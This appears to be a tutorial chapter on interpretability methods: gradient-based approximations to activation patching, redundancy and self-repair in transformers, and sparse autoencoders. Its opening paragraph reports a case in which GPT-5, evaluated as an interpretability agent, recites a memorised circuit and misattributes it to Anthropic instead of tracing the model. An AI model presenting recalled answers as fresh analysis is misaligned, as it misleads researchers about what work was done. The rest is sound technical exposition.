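The circuit is now so well known that it makes a doubtful test for AI systems that do interpretability research. A system that can recall the published circuit may get the right answer without tracing anything. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the name movers and S-inhibition heads and lists "canonical" heads from the literature. The answer credits the work to Anthropic, though Wang and colleagues were at Redwood Research and the University of California, Berkeley.

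## When can gradients replace interventions?

Activation patching needs a separate run for every component, which is impractical for the neurons of a large model. *AtP\** (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Each neuron has a separate activation at every position, so a prompt of 1,024 tokens produces about 2.7 billion activations to patch.

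Researchers can use gradients to estimate what patching each component would do without running each patch. The gradient of an output with respect to an activation is the rate at which the output changes as the activation changes. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, finds them for every activation in a single backward pass through the model.

### Attribution patching

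Let *M*(*a*) be the output of interest, such as a logit difference, as a function of one activation *a*. Patching changes the activation from *a* to *a* + *δ*. Taylor's theorem gives the effect as a series:

*M*(*a* + *δ*) − *M*(*a*) = *M*′(*a*)*δ* + ½*M*″(*a*)*δ*² + …

Activation patching measures the left side. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, keeps only the first term on the right, the gradient times the change in the activation. If the activation is a vector, the method multiplies the change in each number by that number's gradient and adds the results.

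Suppose *M*(*a*) = *a*³ and patching raises *a* from 1 to 2. The true effect is 8 − 1 = 7. The gradient is 3*a*², which is 3 at the starting point, so attribution patching estimates an effect of 3 × (2 − 1) = 3. The estimate is too low because the curve gets steeper as *a* rises, but attribution patching uses only the gradient at the starting point.

The method needs two forward passes to collect the old and new activations, and one backward pass to compute the gradients. These three passes cover every component in the model, however many there are.

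### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, averages the gradient over the whole path from the old activation to the new one:

effect = *δ* × ∫₀¹ *M*′(*a* + *tδ*) d*t*

In the example, the integral of 3(1 + *t*)² from 0 to 1 is exactly 7. In practice, a program estimates the integral by averaging the gradient at a few points. With two points, at 1.25 and 1.75, the gradients are about 4.69 and 9.19, so the estimate is about 6.94.

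To estimate one head's effect with integrated gradients, the researcher has to move that head's activation along the path while holding the others fixed, then repeat this for every other head. Zhang and Wang (2026) calculate in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that taking ten steps for each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, would require 10,240 backward passes per prompt, or about 25 days on one GPU for a single task. Patching measures a head's effect exactly with only one forward run, so there is little reason to use integrated gradients one head at a time.

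### Edge attribution patching

Gradients save the most computation when scoring connections, because a model has far more connections than components. Edge attribution patching, from Aaquib Syed and colleagues, estimates the effect of the edge from component A to component B by multiplying the change in A's output by the gradient with respect to B's input. One backward pass gives the gradients for every component's input. Zhang and Wang scored all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 Small on 100 examples in 1.6 seconds, whereas ACDC would need millions of runs.

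A version with integrated gradients, EAP-IG, took 4.9 seconds. It needs only a few passes for the whole model because it moves all the activations from their old values to their new ones together. But this means that each activation's score can include a share of its interactions with the others. Suppose the output is *a* × *b*, and both activations go from 1 to 2. Changing either one alone raises the output by 1, and changing both raises it by 3. EAP-IG gives each a score of 1.5, because it averages the gradient with respect to each activation while the other is also rising.

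### Saturation and cancellation

Kramár and colleagues identified two reasons why attribution patching misses important components. One is saturation, which occurs when an activation starts where the output curve is flat. If *a* starts at 0 in the cubic example, the gradient is 0, so the estimated effect is also 0, even though raising *a* to 1 would raise the output by 1.

In transformers, gradients give poor estimates of patching effects mainly in attention. Suppose a head splits its attention between two tokens and gives 99.9% to one of them. If patching the head's query makes the two attention scores equal, that token's share falls from 99.9% to 50%, but the gradient at the starting point predicts a fall of about 0.7 percentage points. AtP\*, an improved version of attribution patching, computes the new attention weights exactly and uses gradients only to estimate their effect on the output.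 Doing this for every query and key takes less computation than two forward passes.

The other reason is that a component's direct and indirect effects can cancel. Suppose the activation also has a direct path to the output that subtracts 3*a*, so that *M*(*a*) = *a*³ − 3*a*. Raising *a* from 1 to 2 now changes the output by 7 − 3 = 4. Attribution patching estimates the direct effect correctly as −3 but the indirect effect as 3 instead of 7, so the total is 0 and the component appears to have no effect.

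AtP\* repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradients that flow through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. When it blocks the cubic path, the estimate is −3, so the average is no longer zero. Kramár and colleagues highlight three neurons that this step recovered in Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters. Two of them had direct effects about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, as we would expect from cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

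The AtP\* paper compares methods by how many runs they need to find the most important components, including the runs needed to patch each candidate exactly. A component ranked too high wastes one run, while one ranked too low may never be checked. Attribution patching did better than all the alternatives tested, including patching components in groups, and AtP\* improved on it further. Blocking layers helped less when results were averaged over many pairs of prompts, since cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompts. The paper tested only the order of the components, not the size of the estimated effects.

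### RelP

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) focuses on noisy gradients and on the model's normalisation steps, which rescale the residual stream by its overall size. Patching often changes a vector's direction a lot but its size very little. A gradient estimate extends a straight line from the starting point, so it can wrongly predict a large change in size. RelP holds the size constant during the backward pass. It also holds attention weights constant and treats each activation function as multiplication by a fixed number. These rules come from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for dividing a network's output among its inputs.

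RelP takes the same amount of compute as attribution patching. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both with activation patching on 100 pairs of indirect-object sentences in eight models of up to 7 billion parameters. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the true effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. A few very poor estimates may account for much of this gap, since correlations are sensitive to extreme values and attribution patching is known to do badly on the first MLP layer of GPT-2 Small.

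The gains were smaller for attention outputs, perhaps partly because holding attention weights constant hides any effect that one head has on where another attends. The S-inhibition heads influence the name movers by changing where they attend.

For some functions, RelP's rules can be less accurate than the gradient. If the cubic is written as *a* × *a*² and *a*² is held at its starting value of 1, the estimate for raising *a* from 1 to 2 is 1, further from the true change of 7 than the gradient's estimate of 3. But for lowering *a* to 0, the same rule gives the correct answer, −1, while the gradient gives −3. Researchers therefore have to test RelP on the model they are studying and choose rules that suit its architecture.

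### Second-order correction

Zhang and Wang add the next term of the Taylor series, ½*M*″(*a*)*δ*². In the cubic example, *M*″(1) = 6, so this term is 3 and the estimate rises from 3 to 6. For a vector activation, the second derivatives form a matrix called the Hessian, with an entry for every pair of numbers in the vector. The correction needs only the product of this matrix with the change *δ*, which one extra backward pass can compute without building the matrix.

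Most of the error in attribution patching evidently comes from how later layers respond to a change in the component. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the output as a whole was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting for the activation function's curvature gave errors above 750%, much worse than no correction.

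They argue that AtP\* is incomplete for this reason. On Pythia-410M, a smaller model in the same family as Pythia-12B, their correction reduced the error for attention heads by 77%, compared with 34% for AtP\*. But they used their own implementation of AtP\*, and their description of how it handles cancellation doesn't match the original method, so the comparison may not be fair.

#### The reliability score

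The size of the correction relative to the first estimate gives a reliability score:

*R* = |½*M*″(*a*)*δ*²| / |*M*′(*a*)*δ*|

The cubic example has a score of 3/3 = 1, so the omitted term is as large as the estimate. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half. However, it flagged 40% of all components, and nearly two-thirds of those were false alarms. The score was much better at identifying bad estimates once Zhang and Wang excluded the quarter of components with the smallest effects.

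Screening every component and flagging those with high scores can save time only if the next step takes more computation than the one-step correction, such as patching the flagged components exactly. One recommendation is to apply the one-step correction only to the flagged components, but this saves no time because the correction is part of the score and has already been computed for every component.

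#### Taking several steps

A second-order estimate can be worse than a first-order one if the change is large. If *a* falls from 1 to −2 in the cubic example, the true effect is −9. The first-order estimate happens to be −9 too, but adding the second-order term changes it to +18.

Dividing the change into smaller steps reduces the error. For the original change from 1 to 2, the second-order estimate is 2.25 for the half-step from 1 to 1.5 and 4.5 for the half-step from 1.5 to 2. The total is 6.75, so the error falls from 1 to 0.25. In general, the upper bound on the error is inversely proportional to the square of the number of steps.

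The table shows the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The name task is the indirect-object task, and integrated gradients uses ten steps.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, names | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% | 3.30% |
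| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% | Not run |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% | 17.26% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.65% | 65.58% | 64.41% | 63.91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% | Not run |

On the name task in Pythia-410M, patching changes the activations so much that a single correction more than doubles the error. Five steps bring the error slightly below its uncorrected level. On factual prompts, none of the methods helps much.

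Integrated gradients should converge on the true effect with enough steps, but ten steps leave an error of about 64% on Pythia's factual prompts. On the name task, going from 10 steps to 35 raised the error from 17.26% to 18.47%. The effect may change very abruptly somewhere along the path, or the estimates and the reference may not measure quite the same thing. Zhang and Wang report that five-step correction beats 35-step integrated gradients on the name task with less than a third of the computation, but ten-step integrated gradients did at least as well with the same amount of computation.

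A bad estimate can leave an important head out of a circuit. In GPT-2 Small, head 4.11 (L4H11 in the paper) had the seventh-largest true effect on the name task, at 0.765. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th of 144, so a researcher who kept the top 20 heads would have left it out. Its reliability score was 1.32, well above the threshold. The one-step correction moved it to 12th, but the new estimate of 0.404 was still only about half the true effect.

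#### How much the correction costs

Zhang and Wang give two different accounts of how much computation the correction takes. In their comparisons, they count at least two backward passes per head, which would be more computation than patching each head exactly. Elsewhere, they describe computing the correction for all heads together, and report that this takes less than three times as long as attribution patching. That would make the correction worthwhile, but changing all the heads together means the scores include interactions between them. For the output *a* × *b*, this method would give each activation a score of 1.5, as EAP-IG does. The corrected scores therefore may not always estimate the effect of one head alone.

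### Guided-AP

Exact measurements can also improve the estimates for unpatched components. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (October 2026), Zhang, Zheng and Wang propose a method called Guided-AP. Two of them also wrote *When Attribution Patching Lies*, so the new paper is not independent confirmation of the earlier one.

The simpler version works on one prompt. It relies on the finding that attribution patching often errs in the same direction for many components:

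1. Estimate every component's effect with attribution patching.
2. Patch a small sample that includes components with both large and small estimates, and record the error of each estimate.
3. Add the median of these errors to the estimates of all the components that remain unmeasured.
4. Spend the rest of the budget on patching the components with the largest estimates.

Suppose the sample contains three components. The cubic component has an estimate of 3 and a true effect of 7, so its estimate is too low by 4. The other two estimates are too low by 2 and 5. The median error is 4, so the method adds 4 to the estimate for every component whose effect it did not measure.

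Zhang and colleagues tested Guided-AP on MLP neurons, with 256 exact measurements per layer. Compared with spending the same computing time only on patching the neurons with the largest estimates, Guided-AP lowered the average error by 17–26% on Google's Gemma-2-9B and by 14–18% on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, where 256 measurements cover only 1% of a layer's neurons. The sample has to be representative. When they instead took the median error from the components with the largest estimates, the correction made the results worse in eight of nine settings.

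These gains matter most to someone who needs accurate estimates for all the neurons. On Gemma, both methods found nearly all of the ten most important neurons.

The other version uses many prompts from one task. If attribution patching makes similar errors for a head across prompts, exact measurements on a few prompts can correct the estimate of the head's average effect over the rest. For attention heads on factual prompts, this reduced the error in the averages by 75–79% in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. On the name task in one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the error by 52%. The exact measurements came mostly from prompts where a head's estimated effect was large, and the estimation errors on those prompts may not have been typical.

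Measuring the errors also takes time at the start. Where the correction helped, Zhang and colleagues project that it would make up for that time after 500 to 2,700 prompts. For shorter analyses, they found it better to patch more components directly. The measurements can also help choose which heads to patch on later prompts, but this worked less consistently. With 16 exact measurements per prompt on the name task, it lowered the error by 12% in Qwen3-8B and raised it by 29% in Qwen2.5-7B.

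### Which estimates need an exact check?

How far a gradient estimate can be trusted depends partly on the kind of component. Zhang and Wang report these median errors for Pythia-410M:

| Component | Attribution patching | One-step correction |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 4.1% | 1.1% |
| Neurons, after the activation function | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Neurons, before the activation function | 35.2% | 11.7% |
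| Residual stream | 45.4% | 13.6% |

Attribution patching is therefore reasonable for screening head outputs and neurons, as long as the researcher measures the neurons after their activation function. Queries and keys need the exact attention weights from AtP\*. For whole layers and residual-stream states, Kramár and colleagues suggest ordinary activation patching, since there are usually few enough to test directly.

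Estimates should be checked before they are reported, even when the median error is low, because the errors on the five most important heads were often much larger, and these are the heads a researcher is most likely to write about. Any component that a claim depends on should be measured exactly, and so should components with high reliability scores or estimates close to the cutoff. It also helps to check more candidates than the final circuit will contain. In the GPT-2 example, patching the top 30 heads exactly would have found head 4.11 with about a fifth of the runs needed to patch all 144.

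Components that ranked too low to be checked may still have large effects. Kramár and colleagues test for this by patching random groups of the remaining components. For each component, they compare the average effect of the groups that contain it with that of the groups that don't, and calculate an upper limit on the size of any effect the screening missed. They assume that the effects of patching several components roughly add up, which can fail when one component compensates for another.

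## Why can removing one part give the wrong answer?

Testing components one at a time can give the wrong answer even in a program of six lines. In their paper on ORBS, the tool that slices programs by deleting lines, Binkley and colleagues give an example in C, of which these are the main lines:

```
1  int a = 0, b = 0, x = -1, y = 0;
2  a = 1;
3  b = 1;
4  x = 5 / (a + b);
5  y = (x > 0) ? 1 : 2;
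6  printf("%d\n", y);
```

Line 5 sets `y` to 1 if `x` is positive and to 2 otherwise, so the program prints 1. If someone deletes line 2, `a` stays at 0 and line 4 divides 5 by 1 instead of 2, but the program still prints 1. The same happens if they delete only line 3. Neither line seems to matter when deleted alone, but deleting both makes line 4 divide by zero.

Critical slicing can give the wrong answer because it tests the deletion of each line separately, then removes all the lines that made no difference. It needs only one build per line, so a 563-line program took 563 builds, while ORBS needed between about 1,900 and 2,900. But when Binkley and colleagues tried critical slicing on 37 criteria in ten programs, 26 of the slices were invalid. Five gave different values from the original program and 21 did not compile. This could happen in Python if a block contains only two lines and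 neither affects the criterion. Either line can be deleted alone, but deleting both leaves an empty block, which is a syntax error.

ORBS keeps its earlier deletions and works from the bottom up, so it deletes line 3 and then has to keep line 2. A version that works from the top down deletes line 2 and keeps line 3. Both slices are valid, but neither shows that the deleted line could have replaced the one that was kept.

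### Redundancy and interaction

The two assignments work like a logical OR, because the program runs correctly if either is present. A logical AND needs both parts, as when two changes to an AI product do harm only in combination. The table shows the results of different measurements of parts A and B, where the output is 1 when the function is satisfied and 0 when it isn't.

| Measurement | A or B | A and B |
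|---|---|---|
| Change from removing A | 0 | −1 |
| Change from restoring A after removing both | +1 | 0 |
| Change from removing both | −1 | −1 |
| Shapley value of A | ½ | ½ |
| Shapley value of B | ½ | ½ |
| Interaction term | −1 | +1 |

The first two rows follow the pattern of Heimersheim and Nanda's two imaginary circuits. Removing both parts shows that the pair matters, but gives the same result for both functions.

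Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in game theory in 1953 as a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. We compute it by removing every part, restoring the parts one at a time, and recording how much the output changes at each step. A part's Shapley value is the average change it makes over all possible orders. In the OR function, A adds 1 if it is restored first and nothing if it is restored after B, so its average is ½. In the AND function, A adds nothing if it is restored first and 1 if it is restored after B, so its average is also ½.

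Shapley values always add up to the total change from restoring every part, but patching scores often don't. A part's Shapley value also includes credit for what it does in combination with others. In the earlier example, where the output is *a* × *b* and both activations go from 1 to 2, each activation has a Shapley value of 1.5, the same as its EAP-IG score.

But a Shapley value of ½ could belong to a part that is essential or to one that has a perfect substitute. The interaction term separates the two cases. If *f* is the output with only the listed parts present, then

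interaction = *f*(A, B) − *f*(A) − *f*(B) + *f*(neither)

For OR this is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, because the two parts together achieve less than the sum of what each achieves alone. For AND it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1. An engineer deciding whether A is safe to delete needs this number, or the result of removing A alone, as well as the Shapley value.

### The cost of testing combinations

GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads make 10,296 pairs. Removing each pair once would take about 70 times as many runs as removing each head, which is still feasible for a small model. But there are 487,344 groups of three, and because *n* parts have 2^*n* subsets, the 144 heads have about 2 × 10^43. Even the 26 heads in the indirect-object circuit have 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test only a sample of them.

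Removing parts in pairs can also give the wrong answer. If any one of three parts can produce the output on its own, removing two of them doesn't change the output, and a researcher who tests nothing larger than pairs will conclude that none of the three matters.

Computing exact Shapley values requires the output for every subset of parts. Researchers can make this practical by estimating the values from randomly sampled orders, which takes about 144 runs per order for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small. But the estimates still average over cases where a part's substitutes are present and cases where they are absent. To find redundancy in a large network, researchers need some idea of which combinations of parts to try.

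### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues found redundancy in GPT-2 Small while checking whether they had missed any name movers, the heads that copy the right name to the output. They expected the model to fail when they ablated all three known name movers at once, but the logit difference dropped by only 5%.

They then repeated their path patching experiment on the ablated model and found other heads that now affected the output directly. They selected the eight with the strongest effects and called them backup name movers. In the intact model, four of these already behaved much like name movers, and two attended equally to both names and copied both. The other two mostly copied the repeated name, which is the wrong answer.

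*Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the recovery to two other heads, the negative name movers 10.7 and 11.10, which lower the logit of a name the model is already likely to predict. Ablating the name movers makes "Mary" a weaker prediction, so the negative name movers suppress it less. The backup heads, by contrast, have no large negative effect in the intact model and begin to raise the logit difference only after the ablation.

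Both responses can have the same effect on the final output. Suppose the name movers add 10 to the logit difference. Ablating them lowers the logit difference by only 3 if a backup head's contribution rises from 0 to 7, or if a negative head's contribution rises from −7 to 0. A researcher who measures only the final output cannot tell which of these happened.

Wang and colleagues suggested that backups result from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. This seemed plausible because backups would let the network keep working when other parts were switched off.

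### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues also found compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, where later layers restored about 70% of the logit lost by ablating a middle layer. Dropout therefore cannot be the whole explanation. They named the compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Late MLP layers that had been lowering the logit of the model's preferred answer also lowered it by less. So the larger model showed both responses seen in GPT-2 Small.

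The main source of compensation depended on the depth of the ablated layer. When McGrath and colleagues ablated early layers, changes in later attention layers contributed more. When they ablated attention layer 23 of 32, almost all of the compensation came from MLPs that had been suppressing the answer. At that layer, a linear fit between the ablated layer's direct effect and the size of the compensation explained 92% of the variance between prompts. Fixed opposition to the signal would produce this sort of pattern, though it could have other causes.

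Because of the Hydra effect, a layer can contribute a great deal in the intact model and still look unimportant when ablated. McGrath and colleagues warn that more important components may also be more robust to ablation. That would be a problem for automated circuit searches, which often decide what to keep by measuring the damage from removal. But other layers usually compensated only partly for the ablated one, so the searches would still have some signal to use.

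It is less clear why a network would learn to compensate for damage that never occurs in normal use. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training updates may occasionally break a component, so training would favor robustness even without dropout. They have no direct evidence for this.

### Self-repair on ordinary text

Indirect-object sentences and factual prompts are narrow tests, and ablating a whole layer is a drastic intervention. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads on ordinary text. In their main experiment, they used a million tokens from the training data of Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters, and replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text. They defined self-repair as

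self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

where the logit is that of the correct next token. If a head's direct effect is 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, and the same was true in models of other sizes and families. On average, self-repair restored only part of a head's direct effect. The amount varied so much from token to token that a single figure, such as "later layers restore 70%", would have been wrong for most heads. It ranged from almost none to more than the head's whole direct effect, in which case ablating a helpful head improved the prediction.

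#### The normalisation step

Some self-repair does not involve any later head or neuron. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number *S* that is proportional to its overall size. Ablating a head often makes the stream smaller, because the head's output tends to point in the same direction as the rest. The model then divides by a smaller number *S*′, which enlarges everything that is left. If no later component responds,

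change in logit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × logit + (*S*/*S*′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.02 × 15 = 0.3 and the second removes 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in scale hides more than half of the head's direct effect, even though no other part of the network has taken over its function.

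Rushing and Nanda checked this on a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, using the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest. *S* fell on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, on 99% when they used its mean, and on all of them when they used zero. They therefore suggest either avoiding zero ablation or keeping *S* fixed during the experiment.

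Across many layers, the normalisation step offset around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. The percentages for individual tokens were often extreme, so Rushing and Nanda capped them between 0 and 100%. They treat the average as evidence that the effect exists rather than a precise measurement of it.

#### Neurons that stop opposing

Neurons in the last MLP layer accounted for some of the rest. Many of the neurons that contributed most to self-repair lowered the correct token's logit less after the ablation than they had in the intact model. A few neurons could have a large effect. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the most helpful neuron made up at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases tested.

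The neurons that compensated varied with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda listed the ten neurons that compensated most on each token, and no neuron appeared in more than 16% of the lists. Many other neurons had small changes in opposite directions that largely cancelled out. They concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

They also offered a more speculative explanation of why it occurs. Perhaps the residual stream holds a draft of the answer, and each layer corrects some of the remaining errors. If an early head has already copied the right name, later heads that could also copy it have nothing to correct. If someone ablates the early head, the name is still missing when the stream reaches the later heads, so they copy it. In support of this, they found that backup name movers sometimes move names on ordinary text. These heads also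 move names on the indirect-object task when given the residual stream that the name movers normally receive. However, induction heads and previous token heads did not seem to have replacements, so the explanation probably does not apply to every kind of head.

### Counterweights and the dose of an ablation

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair has a single explanation. On their account, the units that seem to compensate for an ablated component already respond to it in the intact model and counteract its signal. They call these units counterweights. Ablation removes some of the signal, so the counterweights counteract it less, and someone who compares only the model's behavior before and after may think a backup has switched on.

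A single ablation can't show how a unit responds to a signal, because it measures the response at only two points, with the signal intact and with it removed. A unit that stays idle until the signal drops below some level could give the same two measurements as one that responds in proportion. Ahmad and colleagues therefore changed the signal by several different amounts.

They gave four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters a statement and asked whether it was true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model they identified one or two neurons, the core, that accounted for 53–57% of the model's preference for the right verdict. They then set these neurons to various values. If a core neuron's activation is *a* on the statement and *a*′ on its partner, and *m* is the midpoint between them, then setting it to *v* gives a dose of

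λ = 2(*v* − *m*) / (*a* − *a*′)

The dose is +1 in the intact model, −1 when the neuron has the partner's value, and 0 at the midpoint between them, where the neuron no longer pushes the output towards either verdict.

At each dose, they measured how much a later unit contributed to the right verdict. They did this by giving the unit the activation it would have on the partner statement, in a model whose core neurons had the matching dose, and recording how far the model's preference for the right verdict fell. They found that the contribution *E* roughly followed a straight line, or affine law:

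*E*(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the unit contributes using information from elsewhere in the network, and γ is the strength of its response to the core. Counterweights have a negative γ. Units with a positive γ pass on the core's signal and are called relays.

Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, and a later unit has own = −2 and γ = −1.

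| Value given to the core neuron | Dose | Later unit's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (intact model) | +1 | −3 |
| 5 | +0.5 | −2.5 |
| 4 (midpoint) | 0 | −2 |
| 2 (partner's value) | −1 | −1 |
| 0 (zero ablation) | −2 | Outside the law's range |

Setting the neuron to 4 raises the later unit's contribution from −3 to −2. The unit's γ is −1 throughout, and the intermediate value of −2.5 shows that it did not suddenly switch on, but a researcher who sees the rise may report that the unit compensated.

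The example also shows why ablation results vary. Zero ablation gives this pair of statements a dose of −2, which goes beyond a full swap, but it gives a pair with activations of 4.5 and 3.5 a dose of −8. If the neuron's mean over the whole dataset is 5, mean ablation weakens the signal for the first pair (a dose of +0.5) and strengthens it for the second (a dose of +2). Resample ablation may do almost nothing if the new value comes from another true statement, or reverse the signal if it comes from a false one. Some of the noise in earlier studies could therefore come from researchers unknowingly giving different doses.

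#### Results

Ahmad and colleagues chose the later units whose weights promote or suppress words connected with truth and falsity. Of the 81 units that the core could influence, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13, seven showed almost no response and six narrowly missed the statistical cutoff.

They fitted each line using doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested it at +½ and −½. The typical error was 9% of the range over which a unit's contribution varied. Without running the model, they could also partly predict the size of γ from how well a unit's input weights lined up with the core neuron's output. That measure predicted the unit's ordinary contribution about equally well, so it doesn't isolate the response to the core.

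Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, with name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Seven of the ten circuit heads in later layers followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Five of these were backup name movers. The strongest counterweight was negative name mover 10.7, whose γ was seven times as large as the next. Two of the other three heads showed no measurable response. The third, negative name mover 11.10, had a curved response, apparently because much of the core's influence reached it through head 10.7. When they controlled head 10.7 along with the core, the response of 11.10 became nearly straight.

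#### How much does the law explain?

The straight line is an approximation. A slightly curved line through the same three doses predicted the half doses considerably better. Beyond −1 the response levels off and the law fails, which limits its use for explaining ordinary ablations, since they often go further. For example, mean ablation of head 9.6 gave a dose outside the range from −1 to +1 for 40% of the sentence pairs.

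A negative γ also does not show that a unit was working against the answer before the ablation. A unit with own = 1 and γ = −1 contributes 0 at a dose of +1 and 1 at a dose of 0. It fits the law perfectly, but it is a backup that contributed nothing until the core was ablated. Ahmad and colleagues would still say that its response was already in place, since it would react to even a slight weakening of the core. This claim is weaker than saying the unit opposed the core's answer all along, and it fits better with the finding in *Copy Suppression* that backup heads and negative heads behave differently.

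Estimates of how much the normalisation step contributes to compensation differ. Ahmad and colleagues found that it explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far less than the 30% that Rushing and Nanda reported. Both figures could be right, because they are shares of different quantities and come from different interventions. Replacing a whole head's output with one from unrelated text can shrink the residual stream a lot. Moving one or two neurons towards their values on a nearly identical statement probably changes its size much less.

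The largest uncertainty is how far the result applies outside these tasks. The main experiment covers one kind of question with a one-word answer, and the units were not a random sample of the network. Calculating a dose requires a matched partner for each prompt, and most of the text in Rushing and Nanda's study would not have one. Ahmad and colleagues also accept that they have not ruled out true switching, in which a unit ignores the core until someone ablates it. So the evidence supports counterweights as a common cause of self-repair, but it is too early to say they are the only cause.

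### Searching for backups

Whichever explanation is right, a complete list of the parts that can produce an answer has to include those that ordinary ablation misses. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) proposes a way to find them without trying every combination. The researcher first removes a set of components already known to matter, then ablates each of the others and ranks them by how much the first removal increased their effect.

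In the OR function, removing B has no effect while A is present, but changes the output by 1 once A is gone. Removing a part that plays no role has an effect of 0 in both cases. Ablating B or the useless part in the intact system therefore gives the same result. The paper shows more generally that measurements of each unit in the intact model can fail to distinguish idle backups from irrelevant components. The increase in B's effect after A is removed equals the interaction term with its sign reversed.

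In GPT-2 Small, this means removing the three name movers, then testing the other 141 heads one at a time, which takes far fewer runs than testing all 10,296 pairs. The method recovered the known backup heads, and the researchers also applied it to eight models outside the GPT-2 family.

The search has to start from a component the researcher already knows about, and redundancy can hide that component too. Measuring direct effects can help, as it did when Wang and colleagues found the name movers. Denoising can also help, since it can find either part of an OR function.

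## Can a network be divided into parts whose dependencies are easier to trace?

Redundancy hides dependences because several components can do the same job. Dependences are also hard to trace because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. If ablating such a neuron changes an answer, we can't tell from that result which of those things the answer depended on. Researchers have therefore looked for other ways to divide a network, so that each part has one recognisable role.

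### Three features in two neurons

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) give superposition as one likely reason that neurons have mixed roles. In superposition, a model has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts. A feature is therefore a direction in activation space, meaning a particular pattern of activity across the neurons.

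Suppose two neurons have to represent three properties of a text: that it is in French, that it is computer code, and that it is about sport. Each property adds its own pair of numbers to the neurons' activations, which for simplicity can be negative:

French = (1, 0)

code = (−0.5, 0.87)

sport = (−0.5, −0.87)

Drawn as arrows, these pairs point 120° apart. A later layer can read a feature by multiplying each of the two activations by the feature's corresponding number, adding the results, and replacing a negative sum with zero. For a French text, the reading is 1 for French and −0.5 for each of the other two features, which becomes 0. This works for all three features as long as only one is present. If a text is both French and code, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the reading for each of those two features is 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition is therefore most useful for features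 that rarely occur together.

The next table shows the readings after someone sets one neuron to zero.

| Text | Both neurons intact | First neuron ablated | Second neuron ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | French 1 | All 0 | French 1 |
| Code | Code 1 | Code 0.75 | Code 0.25, sport 0.25 |
| Sport | Sport 1 | Sport 0.75 | Code 0.25, sport 0.25 |

Ablating the first neuron removes French and also weakens the other two features. Ablating the second does not affect French but makes code and sport impossible to tell apart. Neither experiment isolates a single feature. A researcher who knew the direction for French could subtract (1, 0) from the activations of the French code, leaving exactly the pattern for code.

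### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to find these directions in a model's recorded activations. It usually has many more features than the model has neurons at that point. Its encoder computes an activation for each feature, and its decoder multiplies each feature's direction by that activation and adds up the results. Training minimises

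‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* × (penalty for active features)

where *x* is the model's activation vector, *x̂* is the reconstruction, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps most features at zero on any one token. Researchers then label each feature by reading the texts on which it is most active.

The reconstruction error is whatever the features fail to reproduce. Suppose an autoencoder for the two neurons has learned features only for French and code. On a text about sport, both readings are negative, so both features stay at 0 and the reconstruction is (0, 0). The model's whole representation of sport is then in the error, which has no label.

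Autoencoder features describe the activations at one place, but tracing also requires knowing how one layer's features produce the next layer's. The MLP's non-linear neurons lie between them and make this hard to work out. A transcoder learns to predict the MLP's output from its input, so its features can replace the neurons. An active transcoder feature adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation, so a researcher can calculate its direct effect on a later feature by multiplication.

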